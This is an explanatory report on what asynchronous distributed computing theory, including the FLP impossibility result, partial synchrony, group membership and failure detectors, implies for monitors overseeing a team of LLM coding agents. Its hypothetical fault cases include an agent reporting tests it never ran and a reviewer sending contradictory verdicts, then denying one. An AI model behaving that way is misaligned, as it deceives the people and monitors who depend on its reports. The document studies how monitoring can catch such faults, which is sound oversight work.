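# What asynchronous distributed computing theory implies for monitoring groups of LLM agents

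## In what sense is a group of LLM agents an asynchronous distributed system?

Distributed computing studies how separate computers work on a common task when they can communicate only by messages. Such systems include replicated databases, airline booking systems and blockchains. Since the late 1970s, researchers have proved many results about what these computers can determine about one another, such as whether a silent one has crashed or which of two is sending false information. Many of the best-known limits concern asynchronous systems, where no one can set an upper bound on how long a message or computation will take.

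Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now also work in groups. Anthropic documents a feature of its programming tool Claude Code in which one session leads a team and several teammates work independently, each with its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at one time). In *Claude Code Swarms*, the engineer Osmani describes how teammates claim work from a shared task list and write to each other directly through a mailbox. Anthropic warns of known limitations in how these teams coordinate tasks and shut down, so a person or program has to monitor them. The theorems of asynchronous distributed computing apply to that monitoring only if the teams meet the theorems' assumptions.

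### Agents, harnesses and a team of seven

A language model alone is a function from text to text. An LLM agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, its own context and the ability to send messages. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens around the model calls, where an agent keeps a record of where it is in a task, observes what its tools return, and then continues, asks for information, checks its progress or stops.

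The harness is the ordinary software that makes this happen. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two duties that matter more for monitoring, routing messages between agents and logging every step. The loop has a definite order. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, treats the output as either a final answer or a tool request, collects any tool result, compresses the context if it has grown past a threshold, and repeats.

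A collective is a group of LLM agents that work at the same time and coordinate through messages or shared files. The example throughout this report is a software team of seven agents. A planner splits a request into tasks, and three coders write the changes. A test runner runs the test suite on each change, a security reviewer approves or rejects it, and a committer merges it into the main codebase once it has passed the tests and been approved. A monitor, which may be a program, another model or a person, reads all seven agents' messages and logs and reports faults or acts on them.

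### Processes, messages and time

Theorists call each participant a process. Aspnes, in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), gives the standard model. Each process has a state. An event delivers zero or more waiting messages to a process, which then changes its state and puts zero or more new messages into its outgoing channels. A message might be the planner's instruction to the second coder to fix the login page. A process cannot see its outgoing channels, so the planner cannot tell whether the instruction has arrived. A process acts only on its own state and the messages it has received. If two histories look the same to the planner, it does the same thing in both, and a central technique for proving impossibility results in this field relies on that fact.

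*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) distinguishes timing models by two upper bounds: Δ, on the time a message takes to arrive, and Φ, on how much faster one process can run than another.

In a synchronous system both bounds exist and the designer knows them in advance, so the protocol can rely on them. Theorists often model such a system as a series of rounds, in which every process computes and every message arrives before the next round begins. If the harness could guarantee a reply from every working coder within sixty seconds, the monitor could treat a longer silence as proof of a fault.

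An asynchronous system has no bounds on message delays or on the relative speeds of its processes. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) also gives the processes no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. Aspnes requires only that every process keep taking steps and that every message eventually arrive. A planner that asks a working coder for a status update will therefore get one, but there is no deadline for the reply. A team whose messages all arrived within a second last month is still asynchronous if nobody can guarantee the same for tomorrow.

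Partial synchrony lies between synchrony and asynchrony, and Dwork and colleagues define two forms of it. In the first, every run has some bound Δ on delays, but its value is unknown and may differ between runs. In the second, the designer knows Δ, but it holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilisation time. A model provider's outage is an example of the second form, because replies come within thirty seconds once the outage ends, but no agent can tell when that will be. Guessing Δ is unsafe, because if the guess is too small, the protocol may soon count every process as faulty. When Δ is unknown, Dwork and colleagues also assume no probability distribution over delays that would let someone estimate the bound by experiment.

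Agent programmers use "asynchronous" in a different sense. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), messaging is asynchronous when the sender takes its next turn immediately, and synchronous when the sender blocks until it gets a reply. This choice doesn't change the timing model, because a coder that blocks on the test runner still has no bound on its wait. Blocking also means that two agents could wait for each other forever. The system in that paper avoids this by waking a sleeping sender whenever the agent it is waiting for goes to sleep.

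### Ways to fail

Theorems in this field usually assume a fixed number n of participants, at most f of which may be faulty, and a particular kind of fault.

| Fault | What the participant does | In the software team |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops for good, having done nothing wrong before | A coder dies halfway through a task |
| Omission | Fails to send a message that the protocol requires | The test runner finishes a run and never sends the result |
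| Commission | Sends a message that no correct run of the protocol could produce | The committer announces a merge for which no approval exists |
| Byzantine | Departs from the protocol in any way, deliberate deception included | A coder reports tests it never ran and withholds the log |

Dwork and colleagues also count failures to receive as omissions: a process may act as though it received only three of the five messages the network delivered to it. Byzantine faults cover everything else in the table. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals surrounding an enemy city try to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Their main concern was a component that gives conflicting information to different parties, which is called equivocation. *From Byzantine Failures to Crash Failures in Message-Passing Systems*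 (2015) describes how a process that should send everyone the same message can instead send one version to some, another to others and nothing to the rest. The security reviewer equivocates if it sends the committer an approval and the planner a rejection of the same change. Equivocation is a Byzantine fault whether the agent is confused or malicious.

Digital signatures make equivocation riskier. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can verify the signature. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, they will discover the contradiction as soon as they compare letters. If the security reviewer had signed both its verdicts, the committer and the planner could show the pair to the monitor, which would not have to trust either of them. The signatures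 would prove that the reviewer issued both verdicts, but not that it looked at the code.

### Safety, liveness and consensus

A system's requirements divide into safety and liveness. Safety means that some bad event never happens, such as the committer merging a change that lacks an approval. This narrow meaning is unrelated to the one in "AI safety". Liveness means that some good event eventually happens, such as a verdict on every change that a coder submits.

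*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite prefix with no continuation in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in the set. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Because a monitor's log is always finite, it can show that the committer merged without an approval but not that the reviewer will never answer.

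Consensus combines a safety property and a liveness property. In the version of Dwork and colleagues, each process starts with a value, and all correct processes must decide on the same value. If they all started with the same value, they must choose that one, which rules out a protocol that always answers "no". Fischer and colleagues give the example of a database spread over several machines, which must all install a transaction or all discard it. The safety property is that no two correct processes disagree, and the liveness property is that each of them eventually decides. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee both in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. Under partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues therefore require safety however long the delays, but a decision only if the bound Δ eventually holds.

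### How well the agents fit the model

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that LLM teams share with distributed systems. Agents are independent, each working from its own context and seeing only part of the task. They coordinate by communicating through prompts and messages. They work concurrently, so one agent may act on information that another has already made out of date. And they are fallible, since an agent can hallucinate, stall or pass on a wrong output, much as a machine can crash or return corrupted data.

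The resemblance shows up in their experiments. Teams of up to five agents worked through sets of twenty programming subtasks, either with a fixed assignment or choosing tasks for themselves. The self-organising teams had problems familiar to database engineers. Two agents would edit the same file at once and silently overwrite each other's changes, or an agent would start a task before its prerequisite existed. The self-organising teams failed a median of 19 tests, against 4 for teams with a fixed assignment.

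A model in which processes only exchange messages can also cover the shared files where those collisions happened. An agent's edit has to travel to wherever the file is stored, so we can treat the codebase as another process, to which the agents send reads and writes.

Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge two mismatches between LLM agents and classical distributed systems. The first is that agents write to each other in natural language, so a security reviewer's "looks fine to me" may or may not be an approval, whereas a classical protocol fixes the form of each message. The second is that classical models tend to assume well-defined failures, while an LLM's failures can be semantic (a well-formed message with wrong content) and probabilistic (the same agent fails on one attempt and succeeds on the next). The language problem looks easier to solve, because a harness can require the verdict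 in a fixed field and leave the prose as a comment. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a probabilistic plane, where the model generates text, from a deterministic one, where ordinary software controls the system. A protocol can run in the deterministic plane. Semantic failure has no such fix, and an agent that gives a wrong answer on time and in the right form doesn't fit neatly into any of the fault classes.

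Actual harnesses differ from the theory in further ways. Fischer and colleagues assume that every process has unlimited storage, but a harness compresses an agent's context when it fills, which may delete a message the agent has received. From outside, this looks like an omission fault on the receiving end. A crashed process in the theory never restarts, but in *Avalon-M1* (2026), where agents work in small organisations under a "CEO" agent, a supervisor restarts any agent that exits with items still in its inbox. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* lets an agent start and terminate sub-agents, so the number of processes, n, can change during a run. LLMs also usually sample their output at random, while processes in the basic model are deterministic. This gap is the least worrying because, as Aspnes notes, the model can be extended with coin flips.

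### Where the delay comes from

In classical distributed systems, delay usually comes from the network. Aspnes measures running time by counting message delay and treating local computation as instantaneous, and considers this fair for nearly any real network whose parts are some distance apart. For LLM agents, computation typically takes longer than message delivery. A message crosses the network in a fraction of a second and then waits for its recipient to finish computing. The definition of asynchrony also covers this case, as course notes from NYU make explicit by allowing any computation to take an unbounded time and the same computation to take different times on different occasions.

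Thinking time varies because a model writes out its reasoning piece by piece, and the length of that reasoning isn't fixed in advance. Tools add delays too. A test suite may take four seconds or an hour, and an agent running in a simple loop waits for the result. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how far the slowest agent lagged behind the average in each round of work. The median lag was 2.64 seconds under fixed assignment and 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up each other's unfinished tasks. These small gaps come from small tasks, and the agents waited for the slowest teammate in every round. The figures show that delay varies, but they are weak evidence about teams that don't work in rounds.

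Requests also queue. *Avalon-M1* has no turn scheduler or fairness policy, and all agents in all organisations share one engine, so a burst of work in one team can slow down another that has never exchanged a message with it. Commercial providers cap how many requests a customer may send per minute, and a harness that hits the cap has to wait and retry. If the committer needs a human's approval before it merges, a request made on Friday evening may wait until Monday.

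The least familiar source of delay is that most agents read their messages only between steps. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle as reading, thinking, replying or calling a tool, and starting over. It presents a framework that lets a model take in new input while it is still thinking, and demonstrates it on streaming video, video games and monitoring. *Avalon-M1* follows the more usual pattern, in which a new message goes into the recipient's inbox and never interrupts a model call or a tool in progress. The message arrives at the next turn boundary at the latest, but this puts no limit on the delay in seconds, because a turn can last any length of time.

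An agent's inbox can also hold more messages than the agent can read in one step. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026), an agent reads at most b messages per step. If it reads them in order of arrival, the k-th message in the queue reaches the model in step ⌈k/b⌉, so with b = 5 and 23 messages ahead of it, the planner's urgent correction reaches the model in the fifth step. If a rule selects which messages to read, some may never be read. That would violate even the asynchronous model's weak assumption that every message eventually arrives, so a designer who wants the classical guarantees must ensure that the rule eventually selects every message.

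Partial synchrony probably describes most teams on most days better than full asynchrony does. Replies tend to come within minutes, and long stalls end. A harness can also give a monitor more information than the theory gives a process. When the last working agent in *Avalon-M1* stops to wait for messages, the CEO agent receives a count of the turns each peer has taken since it last looked, so it can tell a silent worker from an idle one. But nobody can name a delay bound Δ that covers a hard problem, a rate limit and an absent approver. Full asynchrony is the cautious starting assumption, because a safety property that holds under it will hold under whatever delays these sources produce.

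### What the monitor may have to do

Suppose the second coder has sent nothing for forty minutes and two other tasks depend on its change. The monitor may have to detect that an agent has stopped, and its only evidence is silence. Suppose instead that the committer holds an approval, the planner holds a rejection, and the security reviewer denies having sent one of them. The monitor then has to identify a deceptive agent from many messages, some of which are false.

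A single monitor can crash or make a mistake, so an operator may prefer to run several. The monitors then have to agree on whether to remove an agent, which is a consensus problem. If one monitor revokes the second coder's access while another keeps sending it work, that work won't get done. The monitors are processes too, and if they are LLM agents, whatever delays a coder's reply will also delay their votes.

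## Why can a monitor not tell a slow agent from a stopped one?

Suppose again that the second coder has been silent for forty minutes. It may have crashed just after taking its task, or it may be working on a hard bug, with its first message due to reach the monitor in the forty-first minute. Until then the monitor receives the same messages in both cases, because the coder sends none and the other six agents have no more information about it than the monitor has. A monitor acts only on its own state and the messages it has received, so it does the same thing in both cases. If it would declare a crashed coder dead at minute forty, it would also wrongly declare a busy one dead.

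Waiting longer doesn't help, because whatever time limit the monitor uses, in an asynchronous system a working coder's message can arrive just after it. A monitor with no limit avoids false alarms only because it never reports a crash. Asking the coder to confirm that it is running doesn't help either, since the reply may be as late as any other message. An accurate clock measures how long the coder has been silent, but the monitor still doesn't know how long a working coder could stay silent. A monitor that decides randomly is equally likely to declare the coder dead by minute forty whether the coder has crashed or is just too slow to have been heard from. Raising the chance of catching a crash by then therefore raises the chance of wrongly reporting such a slow coder by the same amount.

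A monitor could tell a slow agent from a stopped one if delays had a known bound. Fischer and colleagues assume that, without such a bound, no process can tell whether another has died or is running very slowly. Their theorem is about a less obvious consequence, the effect of this ambiguity on a group that has to reach a joint decision.

### The theorem of 1985

Suppose an operator runs three monitors, A, B and C, which must agree on whether to revoke the second coder's access. Each has read the logs and starts with a vote, either 1 to revoke access or 0 to keep it.

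Fischer and colleagues model each process, here a monitor, as a deterministic machine, possibly with infinitely many states. Messages wait in a buffer. In one step, a process tries to receive a message and gets either one or none, and it may get none even when messages are waiting for it. A process decides by writing 0 or 1 into an output register that it can never overwrite. A process is faulty in a run if it takes only finitely many steps. A run is admissible if at most one process is faulty and every message to a non-faulty process eventually arrives.

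The theorem is that no deterministic protocol solves consensus in every admissible run of an asynchronous system in which one process may crash. More exactly, if a deterministic protocol never lets two processes decide differently and can decide either 0 or 1, it has an admissible run in which no process ever decides.

The protocol fails in some run even though these assumptions favour it, which makes the result stronger. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, a process can send a message to all the others in a single step, and no process sends false information. The protocol also counts as successful if even one process decides, although the operator would want all the working monitors to decide.

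### How the proof works

A configuration consists of the states of all the processes and the messages in the buffer. It is bivalent if both decisions, 0 and 1, are still reachable from it, 0-valent if only 0 is reachable, and 1-valent if only 1 is. The proof shows that a protocol can start in a bivalent configuration, and that an adversary who controls only the timing of messages can keep it in bivalent configurations forever.

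**A bivalent start.** Suppose there were none, so that the starting votes alone fixed the outcome. Line up the votes of A, B and C as 000, 100, 110 and 111, changing one vote at a time. If the protocol respects unanimous votes, 000 leads to 0 and 111 leads to 1, so the outcome must switch somewhere along the line. Say it switches between 100 and 110, which differ only in B's vote. Now let B crash before taking a step. A and C must still be able to decide, since the protocol is supposed to tolerate one crash, and they have received nothing from B. They therefore decide the same thing in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that the outcome switched. So at least one of the two starting configurations is bivalent. (The general proof doesn't need unanimity, only that each outcome is possible from some start.)

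Let C* be any bivalent configuration, and let e be the delivery of a waiting message to a process p. By the lemma, the adversary, starting from C*, can deliver some other messages, then perform e, and end in a configuration that is still bivalent.

Suppose instead that e settles the outcome whenever it happens. Both outcomes are reachable from C*, so e must settle the outcome as 0 at some moments and as 1 at others. There must then be two configurations one step apart, C₀ and C₁, such that e leads to 0 from C₀ and to 1 from C₁. Let e′ be the event that turns C₀ into C₁ (the reverse case works the same way).

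If e and e′ happen at different processes, performing them in either order gives the same configuration, because neither step affects the other. But the outcome would have to be 0 in one order and 1 in the other, which is impossible.

If both events happen at p, their order may matter, but at first only p's state reflects it. If p stops taking steps in C₀, the remaining processes must still be able to reach a decision, because p may have crashed. Once they have decided, p may resume. If p then performs e, the result is the same as if it had performed e before the others moved, so the outcome must be 0. By the same reasoning, if p performs e′ and then e, the outcome must be 1. Both outcomes are therefore still possible after a process has irrevocably decided, which is a contradiction.

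This last case is like that of the silent coder. The others can't wait for p, because it may have crashed, and they can't safely go ahead without it, because it may only be slow.

The adversary builds an endless run by keeping the processes in a queue. At each stage it takes the process at the front and the oldest message waiting for it, uses the lemma to deliver that message while keeping the outcome open, and moves the process to the back. Every process takes infinitely many steps and every message arrives, so the run is admissible, yet no process ever decides. No process crashes in this run, but the monitors stay undecided because each has to allow for the possibility of a crash.

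Fischer and colleagues observed that the database commit protocols of the time all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one delayed process could leave the whole protocol waiting indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every asynchronous commit protocol has such a window.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns agreement among several parties. A single central monitor can raise an alarm about the second coder at any time, because nobody else has to reach the same decision, though the alarm may be false.

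The theorem also doesn't make indecision likely. *Consensus as Collapse Policy* (2026) says that the theorem rules out only a guaranteed final decision, and that concluding distributed coordination cannot make progress under asynchrony is an overreading. A run stays undecided forever only if delays fall in exactly the wrong order at every stage. There is no reason for delays at a model provider to depend on which monitor's vote would decide the outcome, and The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* notes that designers can make the chance of a run that never reaches a decision arbitrarily small.

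The timing of a crash matters too. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that always reaches a decision if a strict majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run, even if nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. In a group of seven monitors, each live monitor announces itself and waits to hear from three others. It then sends out its vote and the names of those three, and waits for the same information from every monitor it learns about, directly or through others. From these reports, the live monitors all identify the same core group of at least four and apply a fixed rule to that group's votes. The monitors can therefore reach a decision even if three of them never launched, but no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one might die during the run.

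The theorem applies only to deterministic protocols. In 1983, Ben-Or found an algorithm that reaches consensus with probability one by letting processes make random choices (Brooker, 2014). Fischer and colleagues themselves suggested requiring termination only with probability one, and called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing.

### Agreeing on whom to exclude

If several monitors can remove agents, they have to keep a common list of the team's members and agree on every change to it. Theorists call this the group membership problem, and they call each version of the list a view.

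Schiper and Toueg, in *From Set Membership to Group Membership*, separate working out which processes are up from agreeing on each view, two tasks that earlier work had mixed together. They call tracking crashes "trivially impossible" in an asynchronous system, for the reason given at the start of this section. Agreeing on the views is also impossible if one process may crash, because agreeing on the next version of any list is a form of consensus. This holds even when the list has nothing to do with crashes, such as a list of unsold seats on a flight.

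Their proof for two processes needs only three runs. Let monitors A and B start with a list that contains both of them.

- B is dead from the start, and A asks to remove it. A must eventually install the list {A}.
- A is dead from the start, and B asks to remove it. B must eventually install the list {B}.
- Both are alive, and each asks to remove the other, but every message between them is delayed until both have installed a new list.

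In the last run, A receives exactly what it would have if B had stopped, so it installs {A}. B likewise installs {B}. Each monitor has then excluded the other and acts as if it alone were in charge.

Schiper and Toueg show that three or more processes could use a working membership service to solve consensus. Each process that starts with 0 asks to remove one particular member, each that starts with 1 asks to remove another, and the first removal from the membership list determines the decision. Since the 1985 theorem rules out the consensus protocol, it also rules out the service.

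Killing any suspected agent, so that the suspicion becomes true, does not solve the problem when all members must agree on the membership list. *On the impossibility of group membership* (1996) shows that the problem stays unsolvable even if the protocol may remove or kill healthy processes that it wrongly suspects. Killing the second coder settles whether it is running, but the monitors still have to agree on which agent to kill.

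A single server that never fails makes the problem easy. In Schiper and Toueg's solution, processes send the server their requests to add or remove members, and the server carries out the requests one at a time and sends out each new list. If A and B ask for each other's removal, the server can carry out the request that arrives first and ignore the one from the monitor it has just removed. This works however long messages take. A harness that keeps the only official list of agents could do this job, and where such a harness exists, I see no reason for several LLM monitors to keep competing lists.

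This approach depends on one server. Schiper and Toueg remove that dependence by replacing the server with a group of copies, which must then reach consensus among themselves. *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem* (Franceschetti and Bruck, 1999) instead weakens the requirement to one that an asynchronous system can meet, which is that processes keep a consistent history in their sequences of views.

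### Does the theorem hold for agents of any intelligence?

A 2026 blog post, *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, applies the 1985 theorem to teams of coding agents. Its author, a verification researcher, is responding to colleagues who expect the next generation of models to be smart enough to solve coordination. Many different programs could satisfy a user's request for an app to track recipes, and agents working in parallel must all write parts of the same one. If one agent picks a networking library that uses callbacks, the agent that integrates the parts has to build around that choice. The post therefore treats the whole project as a consensus problem.

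The paper then argues that the theorem's assumptions hold for LLM agents. Message delays have no bound because agents read their messages only between steps. Agents also sometimes crash by killing their own process or by calling a tool that never finishes. The second case fits the formal definition of a crash because the agent takes no further steps, even if the operating system still lists its process as running.

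The claim about intelligence is also sound, because the proof doesn't limit what a process can compute between messages. The theorem therefore applies to more capable models too, and no planner, however clever, can tell from silence whether a message is on its way.

The post is less careful about what the theorem rules out. Fischer and colleagues proved that some runs never reach a decision, but the post states only that no deterministic protocol can ensure consensus "in bounded time". This weaker claim is nearly trivial, because with unbounded delays, any protocol that has to wait for a message lacks a time bound, even if nothing crashes.

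The post also uses "safe" more broadly than the theorem does, to mean well-formed software that satisfies the user's specification. In the theorem, safety means only that no two processes decide differently, so a team that agrees on a bad design still satisfies it. The post's example of failed liveness is a group of agents that keep reverting each other's design decisions. But this loop could occur even if every message arrived instantly, and it breaks the rule that a decision is final, so it is poor evidence for a theorem about delay.

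*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) argues that classical consensus assumptions are "fundamentally incompatible" with LLM agents because the agents keep changing their answers after reading one another's reasoning. That seems too strong, since the harness can record a decision once and refuse later changes, even if the agents revise their answers. Knowing when an answer is good enough to record is still hard, but that is a separate problem from agreeing on one.

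The post's reply to another objection, that one supervisor could make all the choices, also fails to address the theorem. The author answers that when the supervisor merges one design, other agents' work may conflict with it and be lost. This is a real problem, but it doesn't make agreement impossible. A supervisor that never fails avoids the theorem in the same way as the single membership server.

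The most serious objection is that the theorem covers deterministic processes, while LLM agents usually sample their output at random. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that specifications written for deterministic processes must be reinterpreted "in expectation" for LLM agents. The Harvard lecture notes *Failure detectors* say that determinism is the core of the impossibility proof, because a deterministic server gets information only from its messages. So the post is wrong to apply the theorem to every multi-agent system without qualification.

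Sampling alone does not ensure that a team reaches a decision, however. Fixing in advance every random number the agents draw would make them deterministic, and by the theorem there would again be a run without a decision. Randomised protocols use coin flips in a way that gives such runs probability zero, provided the delays can't depend on future flips. An agent that just words its messages differently each time isn't following such a protocol. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, grants that LLM agents are probabilistic and make semantic errors but maintains that the underlying coordination problems are the same. That is correct for telling a slow agent from a stopped one, because randomness gives the monitor no information about the silent agent.

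### Do a harness's time limits make the system partially synchronous?

The post gives partial synchrony as the standard way around the theorem and describes it as putting upper bounds on message delays, with devices that time out and ask again. But a timeout only determines how long the recipient waits and doesn't make the message arrive.

A harness controls the loop in which an agent runs, so it can limit the work in each turn. Suppose it caps each turn at 8,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time) and one tool call of at most ten minutes. At 20 tokens per second, a turn takes at most 400 + 600 = 1,000 seconds. A message that arrives just after a turn begins may wait 1,000 seconds to be read, and the next turn may take another 1,000. If the coder always answers a message in the turn in which it reads it, the reply comes within about 33 minutes, so forty minutes of silence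 after a question would prove that the coder had stopped.

That proof depends on a speed of 20 tokens per second, which the harness doesn't control. If the provider slows to 2 tokens per second, the same turn can take 4,600 seconds and the reply more than two and a half hours. A token limit caps the amount of computation but not how long it takes, and a request may also wait in a queue before the model writes anything.

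The harness could instead abandon any model call after a fixed number of seconds and count the agent as failed. Dwork and colleagues reject this method, partly because the limit may be too short and partly because consensus protocols guarantee nothing about the decisions of faulty processes. If a harness relabels slow monitors as faulty, two of them can decide differently without violating the protocol, leaving the operator with contradictory orders. Borrill (2026), in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet*, makes the general point that a short timeout produces false failures and a long one produces needless stalls.

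Borrill, who works for a networking company, proposes to avoid timeouts by using network links that complete every exchange within a known time. For LLM agents, this would only fix network communication, which is already fast. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer's *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* extended the 1985 result to various synchrony conditions. As Dwork and colleagues summarise it, consensus can't survive even one crash if either message delays or the relative speeds of processes lack a fixed bound. Fast links are therefore not enough if agents can think for an unlimited time, nor are well-synchronised clocks if message delays have no bound.

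Harness limits still make partial synchrony a reasonable assumption. They stop a runaway tool or an endless chain of reasoning from delaying an agent forever, and the remaining delays come mostly from congestion and outages, which tend to end. The assumption fails for any step without an enforced limit, such as waiting for a human approval that may never come.

Under partial synchrony, Dwork and colleagues proved that consensus is possible, and worked out how many processes it takes to tolerate f faults:

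| Fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | f | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | f | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

An entry of f means that a protocol can tolerate any number of faults. The middle column applies to both forms of partial synchrony. Under partial synchrony, it takes at least three monitors to tolerate one crash. With only two, each would have to be able to decide alone in case the other had crashed, and during a long delay they could decide differently.

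In the protocol for crashes and omissions, the monitors take turns as leader. The leader asks which decisions the others would accept and proposes one only if n − f monitors, including itself, accept it. Each monitor that receives the proposal locks that decision and confirms. It then accepts no other decision unless it learns that another monitor locked a different decision in the same turn or a later turn, in which case it releases its lock. The leader decides once f + 1 monitors have confirmed.

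With three monitors and one possible crash, both thresholds are two. Once a leader has decided to revoke the second coder's access, at least two monitors hold locks on that decision. At most one monitor could still accept a proposal to keep the access, and a proposal needs two monitors to accept it. This argument doesn't depend on timing, so late messages can delay the decision but can't produce two conflicting ones.

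Every working monitor decides within 4(n + 1) rounds after the system stabilises, or 16 rounds for three monitors. The system only has to stay stable until the protocol finishes. If each round took a full 1,000-second agent turn, 16 rounds would take almost four and a half hours, so it is better to let ordinary software exchange the protocol's messages and ask the model only for its initial vote.

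The second coder's silence still doesn't prove that it crashed. Even under partial synchrony, the monitors have no time bound they can rely on at minute forty. They can agree to remove the coder then and still be wrong about whether it had stopped.

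## How good can detection by timeout be, and what may be done on a suspicion?

A monitor can't prove from silence that the second coder has crashed, but it can suspect a crash and act knowing it may be wrong. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) works out how much a group of processes can achieve with suspicions that may be wrong. Each process has a failure detector, a module that lists the processes it currently suspects of having crashed. The module may list a working process and remove it later, and two modules may list different suspects at the same time.

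Chandra and Toueg classify detectors by what they guarantee and leave open how a detector produces its suspicions. A designer can then prove that a protocol works with any detector in a given class, without choosing a specific timeout.

### Completeness and accuracy

Completeness concerns the crashes that a detector must catch. It comes in two grades:

- **Strong completeness:** eventually, every correct process permanently suspects every crashed process.
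- **Weak completeness:** eventually, at least one correct process permanently suspects each crashed process.

A detector that suspects everyone forever meets both conditions and is useless. Accuracy limits the false suspicions, and has four grades:

- **Strong accuracy:** no process suspects another before it crashes.
- **Weak accuracy:** there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
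- **Eventual strong accuracy:** after some time, no correct process suspects any other correct process.
- **Eventual weak accuracy:** after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

Two grades of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes. The symbol ◇ stands for "eventually".

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
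|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong completeness | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| Weak completeness | Quasi-perfect (Q) | Weak (W) | Eventually quasi-perfect (◇Q) | Eventually weak (◇W) |

The two rows are equivalent, because processes can share their suspicions. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to all the others. A process that receives a list adds those suspects to its own and removes the sender, which must have been running when it sent the list. If one monitor permanently suspects a crashed coder, the suspicion therefore spreads to every monitor. Chandra and Toueg prove that the exchange preserves all four kinds of accuracy. That leaves four classes, which differ only in accuracy.

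Some tasks require a perfect detector. Suppose the security reviewer must send one verdict to the whole team. Every working agent must end up with the same result, either that verdict or the notice "the reviewer has crashed", and the notice must be true. Chandra and Toueg show that none of the three weaker classes is enough for this task, even if at most one process may crash. A timeout gives a perfect detector only if delays have a known bound, so a harness that relies on timeouts should report "no message for forty minutes" rather than "crashed".

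### Agreement despite false suspicions

Consensus requires much less. Suppose five monitors, A to E, vote on whether to revoke the second coder's access, and the other four suspect B throughout the run although B is working. Chandra and Toueg's protocol still reaches a decision. The monitors take turns as coordinator, one per round, and each round has four phases:

1. Every monitor sends the coordinator its current estimate of the decision and the number of the round in which it adopted that estimate.
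2. The coordinator waits for estimates from a majority, here three monitors, and sends everyone the most recently adopted one.
3. Each monitor waits until either this proposal arrives or its failure detector suspects the coordinator. In the first case it adopts the proposal and confirms, and in the second it refuses.
4. The coordinator waits for three replies. If all three are confirmations, it announces the decision.

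When B is coordinator, the others may refuse without waiting for its proposal, and the round then fails. B still takes part in the other rounds and also learns the decision. The monitors decide, at the latest, when the turn passes to a working coordinator that nobody suspects any more. Completeness prevents them from waiting forever for a crashed coordinator, and eventual weak accuracy ensures that some coordinator will succeed.

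As in the protocol of Dwork and colleagues, the monitors can't reach two different decisions, because any two majorities share a member. Once three monitors have adopted a value in the same round, every later coordinator receives it from at least one monitor and picks it as the most recent. If the detector keeps making mistakes about every monitor, they may never decide, but they won't reach different decisions. In *The Failure Detector Abstraction*, Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov call such protocols "indulgent" towards their failure detectors, and attribute the need for a correct majority to mistaken suspicions.

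Unless a majority of monitors is guaranteed not to crash, eventual accuracy isn't enough for consensus, because two halves of the group could suspect each other at first and decide separately. Weak accuracy is enough however many monitors crash, since it guarantees that at least one correct monitor is never suspected. Chandra and Toueg also consider detectors whose only accuracy guarantee is a cap on the total number of false suspicions in a run. If f of n monitors may crash and f is at least half of n, such a detector is enough for consensus only if the cap is at most n − f. With four monitors, two of which may crash, the cap can be at most two.

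Eventually weak detectors (◇W) are the weakest of the eight classes, and they are enough for consensus when a majority of processes are correct. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg, in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, proved that no weaker detector is enough. If a deterministic protocol can solve consensus using some detector D, then an algorithm can transform D's output into the output of a ◇W detector. D might output failure information in any form, such as "the second monitor is up and either the third or the fourth has crashed", so the transformation uses the consensus protocol itself to decode it. If half or more of the processes may crash, any detector that supports consensus must be strictly stronger than ◇W.

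Several monitors that must agree therefore need information about failures, however well they reason, unless they use randomness. They don't need much, though. Freiling and colleagues note that ◇S, which is equivalent to ◇W, is also equivalent to a detector that eventually identifies one correct process for all processes to trust.

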